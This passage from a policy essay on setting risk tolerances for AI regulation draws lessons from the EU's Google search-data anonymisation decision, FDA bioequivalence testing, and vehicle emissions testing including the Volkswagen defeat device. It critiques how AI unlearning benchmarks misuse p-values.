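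Long queries are more likely to contain something a user pasted by accident, so Google must also remove those longer than 95% of unique queries in the same language. But people increasingly write long queries, as they would to a chatbot. In its *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026), the Knight-Georgetown Institute asked why the Commission had chosen 95% instead of a higher figure that would preserve more of these valuable queries.

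The European Commission raised the minimum number of users who must share the same combination of region, device and language from 50 in the April draft to 1,000 in the final decision. An attacker's best chance of identifying a user from these details alone fell from 2% to 0.1%. Most users would not notice a difference, because 95% of them are in groups of at least 29,000 by the Commission's calculation (Ted gives 25,000). The stricter minimum mainly affects people with unusual combinations, such as Finnish speakers in rural Portugal. They are easier to identify, but a search engine that wants to serve them will receive less data about their region, or none.

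In May, Google proposed a different compromise, which would replace each rare query with the most similar query that had passed its 30-user threshold. According to PPC Land, the Commission objected that "bus from dundrum to red cow" would become "dundrum to red cow", losing the fact that the user wanted a bus. Over 13 months, fewer than 10% of unique queries would have kept their original wording. The proposal might have protected users better, but rivals would have learned much less about how people phrase their requests.

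### A number for the method, words for the risk

All these thresholds specify how Google must process the data, but none specifies how likely re-identification may be afterwards. The April draft aimed to reduce that risk to a "residual level", and the Knight-Georgetown Institute asked the Commission to state what level it considered acceptable. The institute argued that without a stated goal, nobody could judge whether the thresholds were right.

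The final decision answers with a three-part test, which Ted quotes. The risk is too high for technical measures alone if an attacker can do any of the following:

- choose a particular person and, with significant probability, retrieve some of their searches with high certainty;
- choose a random search and, with significant probability, identify the user with high certainty;
- identify a large number of users with high certainty by reasonably simple methods.

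This is much more precise than "residual". It distinguishes an attack on a chosen person from an attack on whoever is easiest to identify, and the probability of success from the attacker's certainty. But the Commission did not put numbers on "significant", "high" or "large", so it and Google could disagree about what the same experiments had shown.

Google told journalists in April that its security team had needed less than two hours to link searches to named people. The Commission replied that Google had used 10 to 15 engineers and outside experts over at least two months, and that its test lacked the security controls that recipients must have. It also objected that Google had selected extreme cases instead of showing that an attacker could identify a chosen person, a random user or a large number of people.

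Google had also found about 2,400 queries containing a name and an exact address in one week of European data, before applying the threshold of 50. The Commission considered this exceedingly rare, and many of the addresses may have belonged to businesses such as doctors' surgeries. But at that rate there would be about 125,000 such queries a year. The number that would pass the threshold, and the number that would reveal the person searching, matter more than their share of all searches.

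The Commission's own experts tested whether an attacker could link separate searches by the same user. In groups of 1,000 queries, the chance of correctly linking searches on similar topics was as low as 10%, and for unrelated topics the results were close to guessing. This is useful evidence because unrelated searches make a profile revealing. The experts also used a language model to propose 30,000 possible search histories and manually reviewed the five most sensitive. None of the correct ones directly identified anyone. Reviewing the worst cases is a sensible way to look for failures, but five selected cases can't show how often failures occur.

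Google also found an error in the experts' report. For very similar queries in groups of 5,000, the success rate was about 50%, not the 20% they had stated. The Commission called this a clerical mistake that didn't affect its findings, but under a rule with a numerical limit between 20% and 50%, correcting the figure would have changed the verdict.

### Using contracts to cover the rest

The Commission didn't expect the technical measures to be sufficient, so it relies on contracts to reduce the residual risk to an insignificant level. A rival must process the data in an isolated environment, where it can't combine the data with anything else. It must not try to identify anyone or use the data to train a general-purpose AI model, and it must delete the data after 13 months. If it trains a search model on the data, it must first test whether the model reproduces the data in a way that exposes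 users. Independent auditors check the arrangements before the rival receives any data, again within six months of the start of processing, and then every year.

These conditions protect users against risks that no group size can remove, such as a curious employee searching for someone they know. They also cost rivals money and prevent some legitimate uses. But an auditor may not notice a breach, and Google argued that neither it nor the Commission could reliably detect a recipient that secretly re-identified users.

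The contracts also make the decision hard to reconcile with the EDPB's draft guidelines, adopted nine days earlier. Under the guidelines, an attack succeeds if it identifies one person with sufficient confidence, but under the Commission's test a few identifiable people may be an acceptable residual risk, which the contracts then have to control. The guidelines allow contracts to complement technical measures, but the board warns that the parties may change or ignore the contracts, so a contractual ban isn't equivalent to a legal one.

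EDPB chair Talus (2026) had sent the Commission the board's comments on the draft in May. The board accepted that contracts could help in this case because a binding EU decision would impose them, provided that technical measures came first and the overall risk was "in practice, insignificant". But it declined to endorse the approach generally and cautioned that it might not be enough in other circumstances. A lawyer cited in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* (Rijo, 2026) considers the letter incompatible with the board's guidance. The two are compatible only if the isolation and audits leave an insignificant likelihood that anyone will exploit the cases the technical measures miss, and nobody has yet measured that likelihood.

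Google has appealed. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, quotes its complaint that it must share private search histories "without sufficient anonymization". Google and its rivals have opposing commercial interests in whether the data is shared, so the Knight-Georgetown Institute recommended that independent experts evaluate the measures continuously. The Commission will review them every two years and can reopen the case sooner if new tests change the facts.

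A drafter could adapt the three-part test to an AI model and add the missing numbers. For a medical chatbot, the second part might require that an attacker can identify, with at least 90% certainty, the patient behind no more than 1 in 1,000 training records. If an auditor attacked 3,000 random records and never succeeded, the result would support, at 95% confidence, that the chatbot meets this limit for the attacks the auditor tried. But a chatbot trained on a million patients' records could meet the limit with up to 1,000 patients still identifiable. The EDPB's standard protects each of them, so the rule would also need a limit on the risk to any individual patient, and auditors would have to look for the most exposed patients instead of relying on a random sample.

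The contractual half of the Google decision is harder to adapt. It could work for a model that stays on the developer's own servers, but a developer that publishes the parameters can't audit everyone who downloads them. The technical measures alone would then have to reduce the risk to the accepted level.

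## Deciding who must prove what: the record of drug bioequivalence

A rule that sets an acceptable level of remaining risk must also specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. A regulator can accept a product until someone shows that it breaks the rule, or reject it until the maker shows that it complies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) started with the first approach for generic medicines, found that it rewarded poor studies, and switched to the second. A widely used test of whether AI models have forgotten training data still uses the first approach.

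### What a generic drug has to show

A generic drug contains the same amount of the same active ingredient as a brand-name drug, but the rest of the tablet may differ, so it may dissolve faster or slower. Since 1984, US law has let the maker of a generic rely on the brand-name drug's safety and effectiveness trials instead of repeating them. The maker still has to meet the usual manufacturing standards and show what regulators call bioequivalence, which means that its product delivers the ingredient into the blood at about the same rate and to the same extent as the brand-name drug.

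The usual study is a two-way crossover. As *Statistical and regulatory considerations in assessments of interchangeability of biological drug products* describes it, 18 to 60 healthy volunteers take both products, half starting with the generic and half with the brand, with a gap long enough for the first dose to leave the body. Researchers take repeated blood samples and calculate the peak drug concentration and total exposure (the area under a graph of concentration against time). Because everyone takes both products, differences between people largely cancel out.

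No such study can prove that the two products give identical blood levels. A person's levels differ from one dose to the next even when both doses are the same brand-name tablet. Adding volunteers makes the estimate of the average difference more precise but never exact. A maker can show only that any difference between the averages is smaller than some margin.

### When finding no difference was enough

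*Comparing Generic and Innovator Drugs* (Davit, Nwakama and colleagues, 2009) reports that in its early years of reviewing generics, the FDA used the kind of test that most statistics courses teach. The test presumes that the two products have the same average. It produces a p-value, the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if that presumption were true. The generic failed if the p-value was below 5%, which counted as a significant difference, and passed otherwise.

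Passing any generic that showed no significant difference from the brand rewarded makers for collecting weak evidence. Suppose a company tests 12 people on a drug whose blood levels vary by 40% from dose to dose, and its generic delivers 25% less than the brand. The study is so imprecise that this difference isn't significant, and the generic passes. Another company tests 240 people on a drug whose levels vary by 25%, and its generic delivers 5% more than the brand. That difference is significant, so the generic fails even though it is much closer to the brand.

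The FDA then added a second condition, which statisticians call the power approach. A study also needed an estimated 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference if there was one. This excluded the least precise studies, but Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, showed that greater precision could still cause a generic to fail. Suppose the margin is 20 units and a 12-person study measures a difference of 10. The generic passes if the standard error (the typical error of that measurement) is 6 units, but fails if it is only 2, because the study can then establish that the difference isn't zero.

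The power approach also let through more bad products than many of its users believed. Some assumed the false-pass rate was 5% because they ran the test at the 5% level. Schuirmann, a statistician at the FDA, calculated that the rate could reach 6% in a study of 12 people and 12% in a study of about 100. The consultancy BEBAC notes that no other regulator adopted the method.

### Reversing the presumption

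Schuirmann's alternative presumes that the products differ by at least the margin, and the maker has to disprove this. The maker runs two one-sided tests. One has to rule out that the generic delivers too little, and the other that it delivers too much. Under the present limits, the maker must reject both of these statements at the 5% level:

- the true ratio of averages (generic to brand) is 0.80 or less;
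- the true ratio is 1.25 or more.

This is mathematically equivalent to calculating a 90% confidence interval for the ratio and requiring all of it to lie between 80% and 125%. The interval is 90%, not 95%, because it leaves out 5% at each end, and a generic can't be both too weak and too strong. A generic whose true ratio is exactly 80% or 125% therefore has at most a 5% chance of passing, whatever the study's size.

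In Schuirmann's example, the verdicts are reversed. With a standard error of 6 units, the 90% interval around the measured difference of 10 runs from about −1 to 21, so the generic fails. With a standard error of 2, the interval runs from about 6 to 14, and the generic passes.

The limits look lopsided because the calculation uses logarithms. Total exposure depends on factors that multiply, such as the fraction of the dose absorbed and the speed at which the body clears the drug. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which the standard methods require, and evens out the long upper tail that blood levels tend to have. The FDA wants each product to deliver at least 80% as much as the other, so the ratio of generic to brand can be as low as 0.80 or as high as 1/0.80, which is 1.25. On the log scale, these limits are equally far from zero, at −0.223 and +0.223. When Schuirmann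 wrote, the common range was still 80–120%, so the verdict could depend on which product was on top of the fraction.

For a balanced crossover study with *n* volunteers, the interval on the log scale is

ln(observed ratio) ± *t* · *s* · √(2/*n*),

where *s* measures how much one person's levels vary from dose to dose, and *t* is a multiplier of about 1.7 to 1.8 for studies of this size. Suppose that the variation is 25%, which makes *s* about 0.246, and that the generic delivers 5% more than the brand on average. The last column of the table shows how often a generic whose true average is identical to the brand's would pass.

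| Volunteers | 90% interval for the ratio | Verdict | Chance that an identical generic passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.88–1.26 | Fail | 35% |
| 24 | 0.93–1.19 | Pass | 84% |
| 48 | 0.97–1.14 | Pass | 99% |

All three studies would have passed the original no-difference test. The smallest one fails Schuirmann's test because it can't rule out that the generic delivers 26% more than the brand. That failure doesn't show that the generic is a bad copy, and a larger study might still establish that it's equivalent.

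The reversal makes weak evidence count against the applicant. The public's risk of a false pass stays at or below 5% whatever the applicant does, while the applicant can reduce its own risk of a false fail by paying for more volunteers. This division is sensible because the applicant designs the study and decides how much to spend on it. The public still loses when a good generic fails, since generics accounted for 69% of US prescriptions in 2008 but only 16% of prescription spending.

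Tests that reverse the presumption differ in how well they protect the public. The statisticians Hauck and Anderson proposed a more lenient test than Schuirmann's, based on the difference between the two one-sided p-values. If those are 0.44 and 0.40, the study has ruled out neither limit, but the difference is 0.04 and the generic passes. Schuirmann acknowledged that their method had advantages for some moderately imprecise studies, but objected that "there is such a thing as an inadequate study", which should have no chance of passing.

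### Where the 20% came from, and when it changes

Schuirmann left the margin to experts in medicine and pharmacology. According to Davit and colleagues, the FDA's medical experts decided that, for most drugs, a 20% difference in blood concentration would not be clinically significant. Doctors can check this judgement for a particular drug against what they know about how patients respond to different doses.

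Small differences in dose matter more for some drugs. Slightly too much warfarin, which prevents blood clots, may cause bleeding, and slightly too little may allow a clot. For drugs with such a narrow safe range, European regulators normally tighten the accepted range to 90.00–111.11%. The 24-person study in the table would fail under that standard. The FDA has also tightened standards outside the bioequivalence test. After clinical concerns about levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, it reduced the permitted variation in tablet strength for every version, including brand-name ones.

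Even an identical generic may fail a small trial if the drug is highly variable, meaning that its levels differ by 30% or more between doses in the same person. If the variation is 50%, an identical generic needs roughly 80 volunteers for an 80% chance of passing, compared with about two dozen if the variation is 25%. The FDA therefore allows makers to scale the limits to the brand's variability, with a separate limit on the observed ratio of generic to brand levels. Regulators accept this because the brand has proved safe and effective even though patients' levels fluctuate. Without such evidence, a wider margin for noisier products would again reward noise, which Schuirmann's test had stopped.

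### What an international rule settles in advance

Drug regulators agree on common standards through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Its first bioequivalence guideline, *Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (M13A, 2024), covers ordinary tablets and capsules. It uses the same range but gives it to two decimal places, 80.00–125.00%, so a lower confidence limit of 79.96% fails.

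The FDA had generally recommended one study on an empty stomach and another after food, while the European Medicines Agency usually recommended only the first (Zhang, 2024, *ICH M13A*). M13A's main practical change for US applicants is that one study is enough unless food is likely to affect the two products differently, for instance because the ingredient dissolves poorly and the maker relies on a complex formulation. The FDA revised more than 800 of its product guidances to match (Eglovitch, 2024, *FDA revises more than 800 PSGs in line with ICH M13A*). M13A took effect in the EU on 25 January 2025 (European Medicines Agency, 2024, *ICH M13A Guideline on bioequivalence for immediate-release solid oral dosage forms*).

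In August the council adopted its companion M13B, ICH's *Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2026), which covers waivers for additional strengths. *Navigating the Draft ICH M13B Additional Strengths Biowaiver Guideline* (Zhang, Tampal and Raines, 2025) describes the draft version, which lets a maker who has tested one strength of tablet in people skip human studies of the others if their recipes are proportional and they dissolve similarly in the laboratory. A third guideline will cover highly variable drugs and those with a narrow safe range, but the FDA didn't expect a draft before June 2027.

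Much of M13A stops applicants from choosing the rules after seeing the results. The applicant must specify the statistical model in advance and document any exclusion of volunteers before the laboratory analyzes their blood. The applicant can't drop a value just because it is extreme. If it tests several versions of a generic, hoping that any one will pass, it may have to meet a stricter standard to account for the extra chances of passing.

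M13A also favours conditions likely to expose a difference. If patients may take a chewable tablet with or without water, for example, the volunteers take it without water. A confidence interval does not protect against invented data, so applicants must also report inspections of the study sites from the past five years and keep records that allow someone else to repeat the analysis.

### How well the test has worked

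Davit and colleagues collected 2,070 studies of generics that the FDA approved between 1996 and 2007. The ratio of generic to brand averaged 1.00, and the average difference between the two was 4.35% in peak concentration and 3.56% in total exposure. Total exposure differed by less than 10% in nearly 98% of the studies. The whole confidence interval has to fit inside the 80–125% range, not just the observed ratio. A generic that delivers 20% less or 25% more than the brand therefore almost always fails, though people often assume the range allows it.

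The evidence has a serious gap because all 2,070 studies had passed, and makers didn't have to submit failed ones until July 2009. Nobody knows how many failed. If a generic has a 5% chance of passing each study, a maker who runs ten has a 40% chance of at least one pass. M13A now requires applicants to list every relevant study, whatever its outcome.

Some doctors doubt that a test on healthy volunteers is enough for every patient. The American Academy of Neurology opposed switching people with epilepsy to generics without their doctor's approval, after reports of seizures in some who had switched. The American Society of Transplantation wanted clear labelling of generics that prevent organ rejection. When 975 Israeli patients changed from brand-name warfarin to a generic, some needed higher doses to stay stable.

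Studies of patients have mostly been reassuring. Davit and colleagues cite a study of 49,673 users of metoprolol, a heart drug, that found no difference in serious heart problems between brand and generic after adjusting for other factors, and a review of 47 studies of heart and circulation drugs in which nearly all clinical outcomes were similar. But average outcomes may not show whether a few patients do worse. The FDA has since encouraged generic makers to investigate reported treatment failures, while acknowledging that it lacks the money to run such studies and the power to make companies run them.

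The maker of a generic liquid version of cyclosporine, which prevents organ rejection, found that its product wasn't equivalent to the brand when people took both in apple juice. The approval had established equivalence only under the original test conditions.

### The old error in an AI benchmark

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built *TOFU*, a benchmark for unlearning methods. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and trained language models on this material. Each method must make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the invented authors. The benchmark then compares that model with a reference model that was never trained on those authors.

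For each question about a forgotten author, the testers divide the average probability that the model gives to several wrong answers by the probability it gives to a reworded correct answer. A model that retains information about the author gives more probability to the correct answer, so its ratios are low. The testers then find the largest gap, *D*, between the cumulative distributions of the two models' ratios. For instance, if 60% of one model's ratios and 40% of the other's fall below some value, the gap there is 0.2. The testers use a standard method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, to convert *D* into a p-value. Maini and colleagues call this p-value forget quality and treat a high value as a sign of strong forgetting.

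This repeats the FDA's early mistake, because a high p-value may only mean that the test had too few questions. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives an approximation that makes the problem easy to see. With *n* questions,

p ≈ 2e<sup>−*nD*²</sup>.

The table applies it to the three versions of the task, using the common pass mark of p above 0.05.

| Authors to forget | Questions | p-value if *D* = 0.2 | Largest gap that passes |
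|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.0007 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.0000002 | 0.10 |

A model with the same gap from the reference model passes easily on 40 questions and fails clearly on 400. A law that adopted this pass mark and let developers choose the number of questions would give them a reason to ask as few as possible.

Maini and colleagues mainly used the measure to show that existing methods didn't work, which is reasonable because a low p-value is good evidence of a difference. Ranking methods on the same set of questions is also reasonable. Researchers go wrong when they treat a high p-value as proof of success. *DP2Unlearning* (2025), for example, describes a p-value of 0.05 or more as "indicating good forgetting". *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* reports p-values of 0.77 and 0.92 for its method on the two-author task, but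 with 40 questions there could still be a substantial difference even at these values.

The result also depends on which correct answer the testers use. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran gradient ascent, a simple unlearning method, on a model with the two-author task. They report forget quality as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so the pass mark is about −1.3. The score rose from −20.73 to −5.03, which still fails but looks like progress. But the model still reproduced original answers about the forgotten authors word for word. When they used the original answers instead of reworded ones, the score dropped to −31.05.

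The opposite mistake is to treat a failed equivalence test as proof of a difference. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether unlearning had returned models to their original behaviour, using an equivalence margin of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the comparisons passed, and the paper concludes that the models had not returned to their original behaviour. That is plausible for a measure of plot similarity, which differed by 0.19. But a measure of narrative voice in Dutch differed by only 0.021, well inside the margin, so that failure shows only that the evidence was too imprecise to establish equivalence. A regulator could reasonably refuse approval on that result, but it would need stronger evidence to accuse the developer of breaking a rule.

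### Setting up an equivalence test for a model

Equivalence tests have begun to appear in AI research. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses them to test claims that shrinking a model hardly changes its accuracy, and states in advance that failing to find a difference will not count as equivalence. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) uses them to compare unlearning methods and notes that earlier work in the field seems to have judged similarity by inspection.

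Suppose a hospital chatbot has to forget some patients, and the rule requires its accuracy on questions about them to be within 5 percentage points of a reference model's. (Too few correct answers can also reveal the deletion.) The reference model gets 10% right by guessing, and the chatbot gets 13% right after unlearning. If the questions are independent, the results are as follows.

| Questions to each model | 90% interval for the difference, in points | No-difference test | Equivalence test |
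|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −8.7 to 14.7 | Pass | Fail |
| 400 | −0.7 to 6.7 | Pass | Fail |
| 2,000 | 1.3 to 4.7 | Fail | Pass |

The two tests give opposite verdicts in every row. With 2,000 questions, the developer has shown that the unlearned model scores slightly higher than the reference model, and that the difference is within the margin. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) recommends publishing the interval and the margin, so readers can see how the verdict would change under a different margin. For a dangerous capability, the rule would need only the upper limit, because nobody is harmed if a model scores lower than the reference model on questions about making poisons.

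Training randomness adds another source of variation. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) shows that a sensitive test can reject even a model that the developer properly retrained from scratch with different training settings. It proposes a test on three samples instead of two, but the developer would still fail only if the test found evidence that unlearning failed, so weak data would still favour the developer.

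An equivalence test can account for this variation if the developer repeats both the unlearning and the reference training several times, but cost limits the number of repetitions. Maini and colleagues point out that a 2023 unlearning competition used more than 500 copies of a model, a number that isn't feasible for large language models.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

The 20% margin for drugs rests on medical judgement about how differences in blood levels affect patients. Nobody has comparable knowledge about a 5-point difference in an AI model's answers. The paper on unlearning methods uses a margin of 5 points because retraining the same image model changed the results by about 3 to 4 points, and it treats a difference of that size as unimportant to an attacker. This variation indicates how small a margin researchers can test, but legislators can't determine from it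 how much leakage is acceptable. Basing the margin on this variation could also give developers with less stable training a wider margin, without the safety evidence that justifies one for highly variable drugs.

A drafter can make the choice clearer by working out what the margin would permit. If people ask the hospital chatbot a million questions a year about patients it should have forgotten, a margin of 5 percentage points permits up to 50,000 more correct answers than the reference model would give. Some of those answers might reveal a diagnosis and others only a home town, so the rule would need different margins for different kinds of information, much as drug regulators use a narrower range for warfarin.

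A deeper problem is that averages can hide individual differences, even for drugs. A generic could deliver 30% more drug than the brand to half of the volunteers and 23% less to the other half. Every volunteer would fall outside the 80–125% range, but the average ratio would be 1.00. With 24 volunteers and the usual 25% variation, the 90% interval would be about 0.86–1.17, and the generic would pass. Similarly, an unlearned model could match the reference model on average while retaining everything it learned from one patient's data.

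*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops equivalence tests that compare entire distributions and can detect when two sets of results have the same average but a different spread. But one patient among 10,000 hardly changes either the average or the distribution. The paper also finds that tests which assume normally distributed data can produce too many false passes when samples are small.

M13A is stricter about pills that combine several drugs, because the whole product fails if any one ingredient fails. A rule could similarly require a model to pass separately for each erased person, but the risk of a false fail would grow with the number of people. If the developer had erased 1,000 people properly and the model had a 99% chance of passing for each, its chance of passing for all 1,000 would be about 1 in 23,000. To make that chance reasonable, the tester would need far more evidence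 about each person, and there wouldn't be enough for someone with only three records in the training data.

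## Testing products in use and preventing test cheating: the record of vehicle emissions

A bioequivalence study usually ends before a generic drug goes on sale, and a tablet dissolves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. Cars are harder to regulate because their emissions rise as parts wear out, and because engine software can make a car run cleanly during an official test and pollute heavily on the road. Regulators therefore check cars at several stages, from prototypes to ageing cars, and now also look for software that detects when a car is being tested.

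Most of the problems have involved nitrogen oxides (NOx), lung-irritating gases that diesel engines produce in large amounts. The EU sets emission limits in numbered standards. According to Sharecast's *EU court backs cities' challenge on pollution limits*, the NOx limit fell from 250 milligrams per kilometre under Euro 4 to 180 under Euro 5 and 80 under Euro 6. Euro 7 began to apply to new types of car on 29 November 2026.

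### From the prototype to the used car

Before selling a new type of car in the EU, a manufacturer needs approval from a national authority. It supplies a car that represents the type, and a laboratory runs the car on rollers through a set sequence of speeds and measures the exhaust. If the car passes this and the other required tests, the approval covers every car of that type. But the manufacturer chooses and prepares the test car, so the result shows what the design can achieve in favourable conditions, and the cars customers drive may emit more.

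The next check takes place at the factory. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1706* (2025), which contains the detailed exhaust procedures for Euro 7, requires manufacturers to test cars from the production line at set intervals, and authorities to audit them and run their own tests. Some of the sampling is lenient. An authority that doubts production quality can check for fumes escaping from inside the engine by testing one randomly chosen car. If that car fails, the authority tests four more, and production still passes if at least three of those do. A factory would pass 96% of the time if one car in five were defective, and 66% of the time if half were. The plan would reliably catch a design fault that affects every car, but not scattered manufacturing defects.

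In-service checks use cars that people already own. The EU's rules for Euro 6 cars, available on EUR-Lex, apply until a car is five years old or has travelled 100,000 km. The tester measures one car at a time and records whether it exceeds the limit. The tester then uses a chart in the regulation to convert the number of cars tested and the number over the limit into a verdict of pass, fail or undecided. If it's undecided, the tester adds another car. A sample must include at least three cars before it can pass, and it can't include more than ten.

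The process ends early when cars far exceed the limit. The whole sample fails if one car emits at least 2.5 times the limit or two cars emit at least 1.3 times the limit. If the limit is 80 mg/km, the thresholds are 200 mg/km for one car and 104 mg/km for two. An AI rule could similarly fail a model after it gives one complete recipe for a poison, or several answers that each reveal part of one.

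Testing one car at a time saves money because a clearly good or clearly bad type needs few tests. But three passes are weak evidence about all the cars of that type on the road. They show with 95% confidence only that fewer than 63% exceed the limit. If 30% of a type's cars were slightly over the limit, the first three tested would all comply about a third of the time.

Manufacturers must start a new check of each family (a group of cars with similar emissions technology) at least every 24 months. The authority that approved the cars must test at least 5% of each manufacturer's families every year, or at least two families where available. Britain has kept the 5% minimum, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *In-Service Conformity (ISC)*. If authorities tested 5% a year and chose at random, a family would have a 23% chance of an official check within five years. In practice, they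 use warranty claims, roadside measurements and earlier road tests to pick the families most likely to fail, and may add some at random. Authorities find more failures per test this way, but the failure rate in these tests overstates how common failures are among cars in general.

The rules also require testers to exclude a car if someone has tampered with it, used the wrong fuel or kept driving without a proper repair after a fault code appeared. This is fair to manufacturers, which can't control how owners treat their cars, but it leaves out exhaust that people still breathe. Drafters of AI rules must similarly decide whether to count failures that users cause by misusing a model.

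Testers must announce a check before the first test and report every result, including invalid ones. They can submit results to only one open procedure for the same family and type of test. As in drug regulation, these rules prevent a manufacturer from reporting only its best sample.

### How manufacturers exploited a predictable test

Until 2017, the EU's laboratory test for new vehicle types was the New European Driving Cycle. It took about 20 minutes in a warm room, with gentle acceleration, and anyone could look up the required speed at each second. Manufacturers could legally prepare for it, for instance by fully charging the battery beforehand. Authorities also accepted the carbon dioxide figure a manufacturer declared if the measured figure was no more than 4% higher. Manufacturers knew this tolerance in advance, so they could declare up to about 4% less than they expected to measure.

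The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, compared official carbon dioxide figures with the fuel that drivers actually used. The average gap grew from about 8% for cars sold in 2001 to 39% for cars sold in 2017. Some of the increase came from equipment such as air conditioning, which was switched off during the test, but manufacturers had also become better at exploiting the test. The gap for NOx was far larger. In 2014 the ICCT estimated that Euro 6 diesel cars emitted, on average, about seven times the legal limit on the road, although every model had passed the laboratory test.

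Volkswagen went further by installing a defeat device, a feature that makes emission controls less effective outside the test. Engineers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit of 43 mg/km, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally met the limit on the road, so it was achievable.

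Volkswagen told regulators that technical problems and unusual driving conditions explained the results, and in December 2014 it began recalling cars for a software update. California's regulator then tested updated cars and found they still polluted too much. It also devised a laboratory test that repeated one part of the official cycle many times, and a test car's NOx emissions rose as the test went on. After US regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models, Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015.

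The software monitored the speed, the air pressure, how long the engine had been running and the steering wheel, which nobody turns during a laboratory test. When the readings matched a test, the car used its emission controls fully. At other times it switched to a setting that produced up to 40 times the permitted NOx. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

American and European law already banned defeat devices, but the devices went undetected. Regulators had kept running the same test, which made it easy for software to recognise.

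The law was also unclear about some defeat devices, because the EU allowed exceptions to protect the engine. Volkswagen's replacement software cleaned the exhaust fully only when the outside temperature was between 15 and 33 °C. In July 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this software was also a defeat device, and that engine protection can't justify a device that would have to operate for most of the year in normal driving.

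### Road testing and the conformity factor

The EU's main response was a road test for "real driving emissions". A tester attaches portable instruments to the exhaust and drives in town, on country roads and on motorways for 90 to 120 minutes. Traffic, weather and hills differ each time, so a manufacturer can't tune a car to a single sequence of speeds. Work on the test started before the Volkswagen scandal, and the test became binding for new types of car in September 2017.

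Portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones, and many existing designs couldn't meet the limit on the road. The European Commission, which wrote the procedure, therefore multiplied the limit by a "conformity factor".

| Conformity factor | NOx allowed on the road (limit: 80 mg/km) | Applied to new types from |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 168 mg/km | September 2017 |
| 1.43 | 114 mg/km | January 2020 |
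| 1.1 | 88 mg/km | September 2023 |

The factor was originally meant to fall from 2.1 to 1.5, with the remaining 0.5 as a margin for instrument error. By that reckoning, 40 of the extra 88 mg/km allowed in 2017 covered measurement error, which protected manufacturers whose compliant cars happened to give high readings. The other 48 permitted more pollution to give manufacturers time to improve their cars. Because the Commission combined the two allowances in one number, it was hard to see how large each one was.

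Even an allowance meant only for measurement error lets some cars that break the limit pass. If an instrument can be wrong by 43% in either direction, a car that emits 200 mg/km could give a reading of 114 and pass. Putting the margin on the other side of the limit, as the EDPB recommends for anonymised data, would protect the public but fail more compliant cars.

In February 2016 the European Parliament voted by 323 to 317 against a motion to block the factor. Paris, Brussels and Madrid then challenged the factor in court, arguing that it prevented them from restricting polluting cars on their streets. They won in December 2018, when the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, partly annulled the regulation. It ruled that the Commission could not use rules on test procedures to change the Euro 6 limits, because Parliament and the Council had set those limits in legislation (General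 Court of the European Union, *Press Release No 198/18*, 2018).

On the argument about measurement, the court said that even if technical constraints justified some adjustment, one this large made it "impossible to know whether the Euro 6 standard is complied with" (quoted in Planetizen, 2018). ClientEarth, an environmental law group, similarly complained in *Cities win challenge to protect people's health* (2018) that the factor had undermined a test meant to address the scandal.

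The Commission appealed in February 2019, according to Climate Case Chart's *Germany v Ville de Paris and Others*. Germany and Hungary also appealed. The Commission also proposed that Parliament and the Council write the factors into the legislation itself. In January 2022 the Court of Justice set the judgment aside because the cities had no standing to sue. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 2/22* (2022) explains that the rules on approving vehicles concern the sale of new cars, not their later use. The factor therefore didn't stop the cities from restricting traffic, and they weren't "directly concerned" by it.

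The Court of Justice did not decide whether the Commission had the power to loosen the limit. The 2018 judgment no longer has legal force, but the Court did not reject its reasoning on that question.

Euro 7 seems to have dropped the factor. Under the Commission's 2025 regulation, the final result of any valid road test must not exceed the limits in the legislation. Manufacturers may also declare a lower maximum for their own cars. The Euro 6 rules added a measurement margin to this declared value, but the Euro 7 rules do not. The United Nations test method used to calculate the final result could still include an allowance.

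### Who may set a tolerance for AI?

An AI law that sounds absolute can lead to the same dispute. Suppose a legislature bans models from giving instructions for making a poison, and a regulator writes the test. If the regulator requires 3,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, but the regulator has not approved any known violation. If it passes models that gave the instructions in two of 3,000 trials, it has permitted something the legislature banned. The General Court's reasoning would seriously threaten the second test but probably not the first.

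The safest solution is for the legislature to set the tolerance itself, or to authorise a regulator to set it within a stated maximum. Euro 7 sets the tolerance for ageing cars in an annex to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024), which lists the multipliers that relax the limits late in a car's life, so the Commission doesn't need to set them. Flexible wording also helps. A regulator that puts a number on "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, the phrase in the EU's ban on AI-generated intimate images, is interpreting the law, but putting a number on an unqualified "must not" may amend it.

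A drafter should also separate allowances for measurement error, which should shrink as tests improve, from allowances that give developers time to adapt, which need an end date. The law should specify who can challenge a tolerance, because the people exposed to the extra risk may otherwise lack standing, as the three cities did.

The Court of Justice's ruling left the cities free to restrict cars that had passed the emissions tests. Legislators could similarly make clear that approval to sell an AI model doesn't oblige a hospital or school to allow its use.

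### What Euro 7 does about cheating

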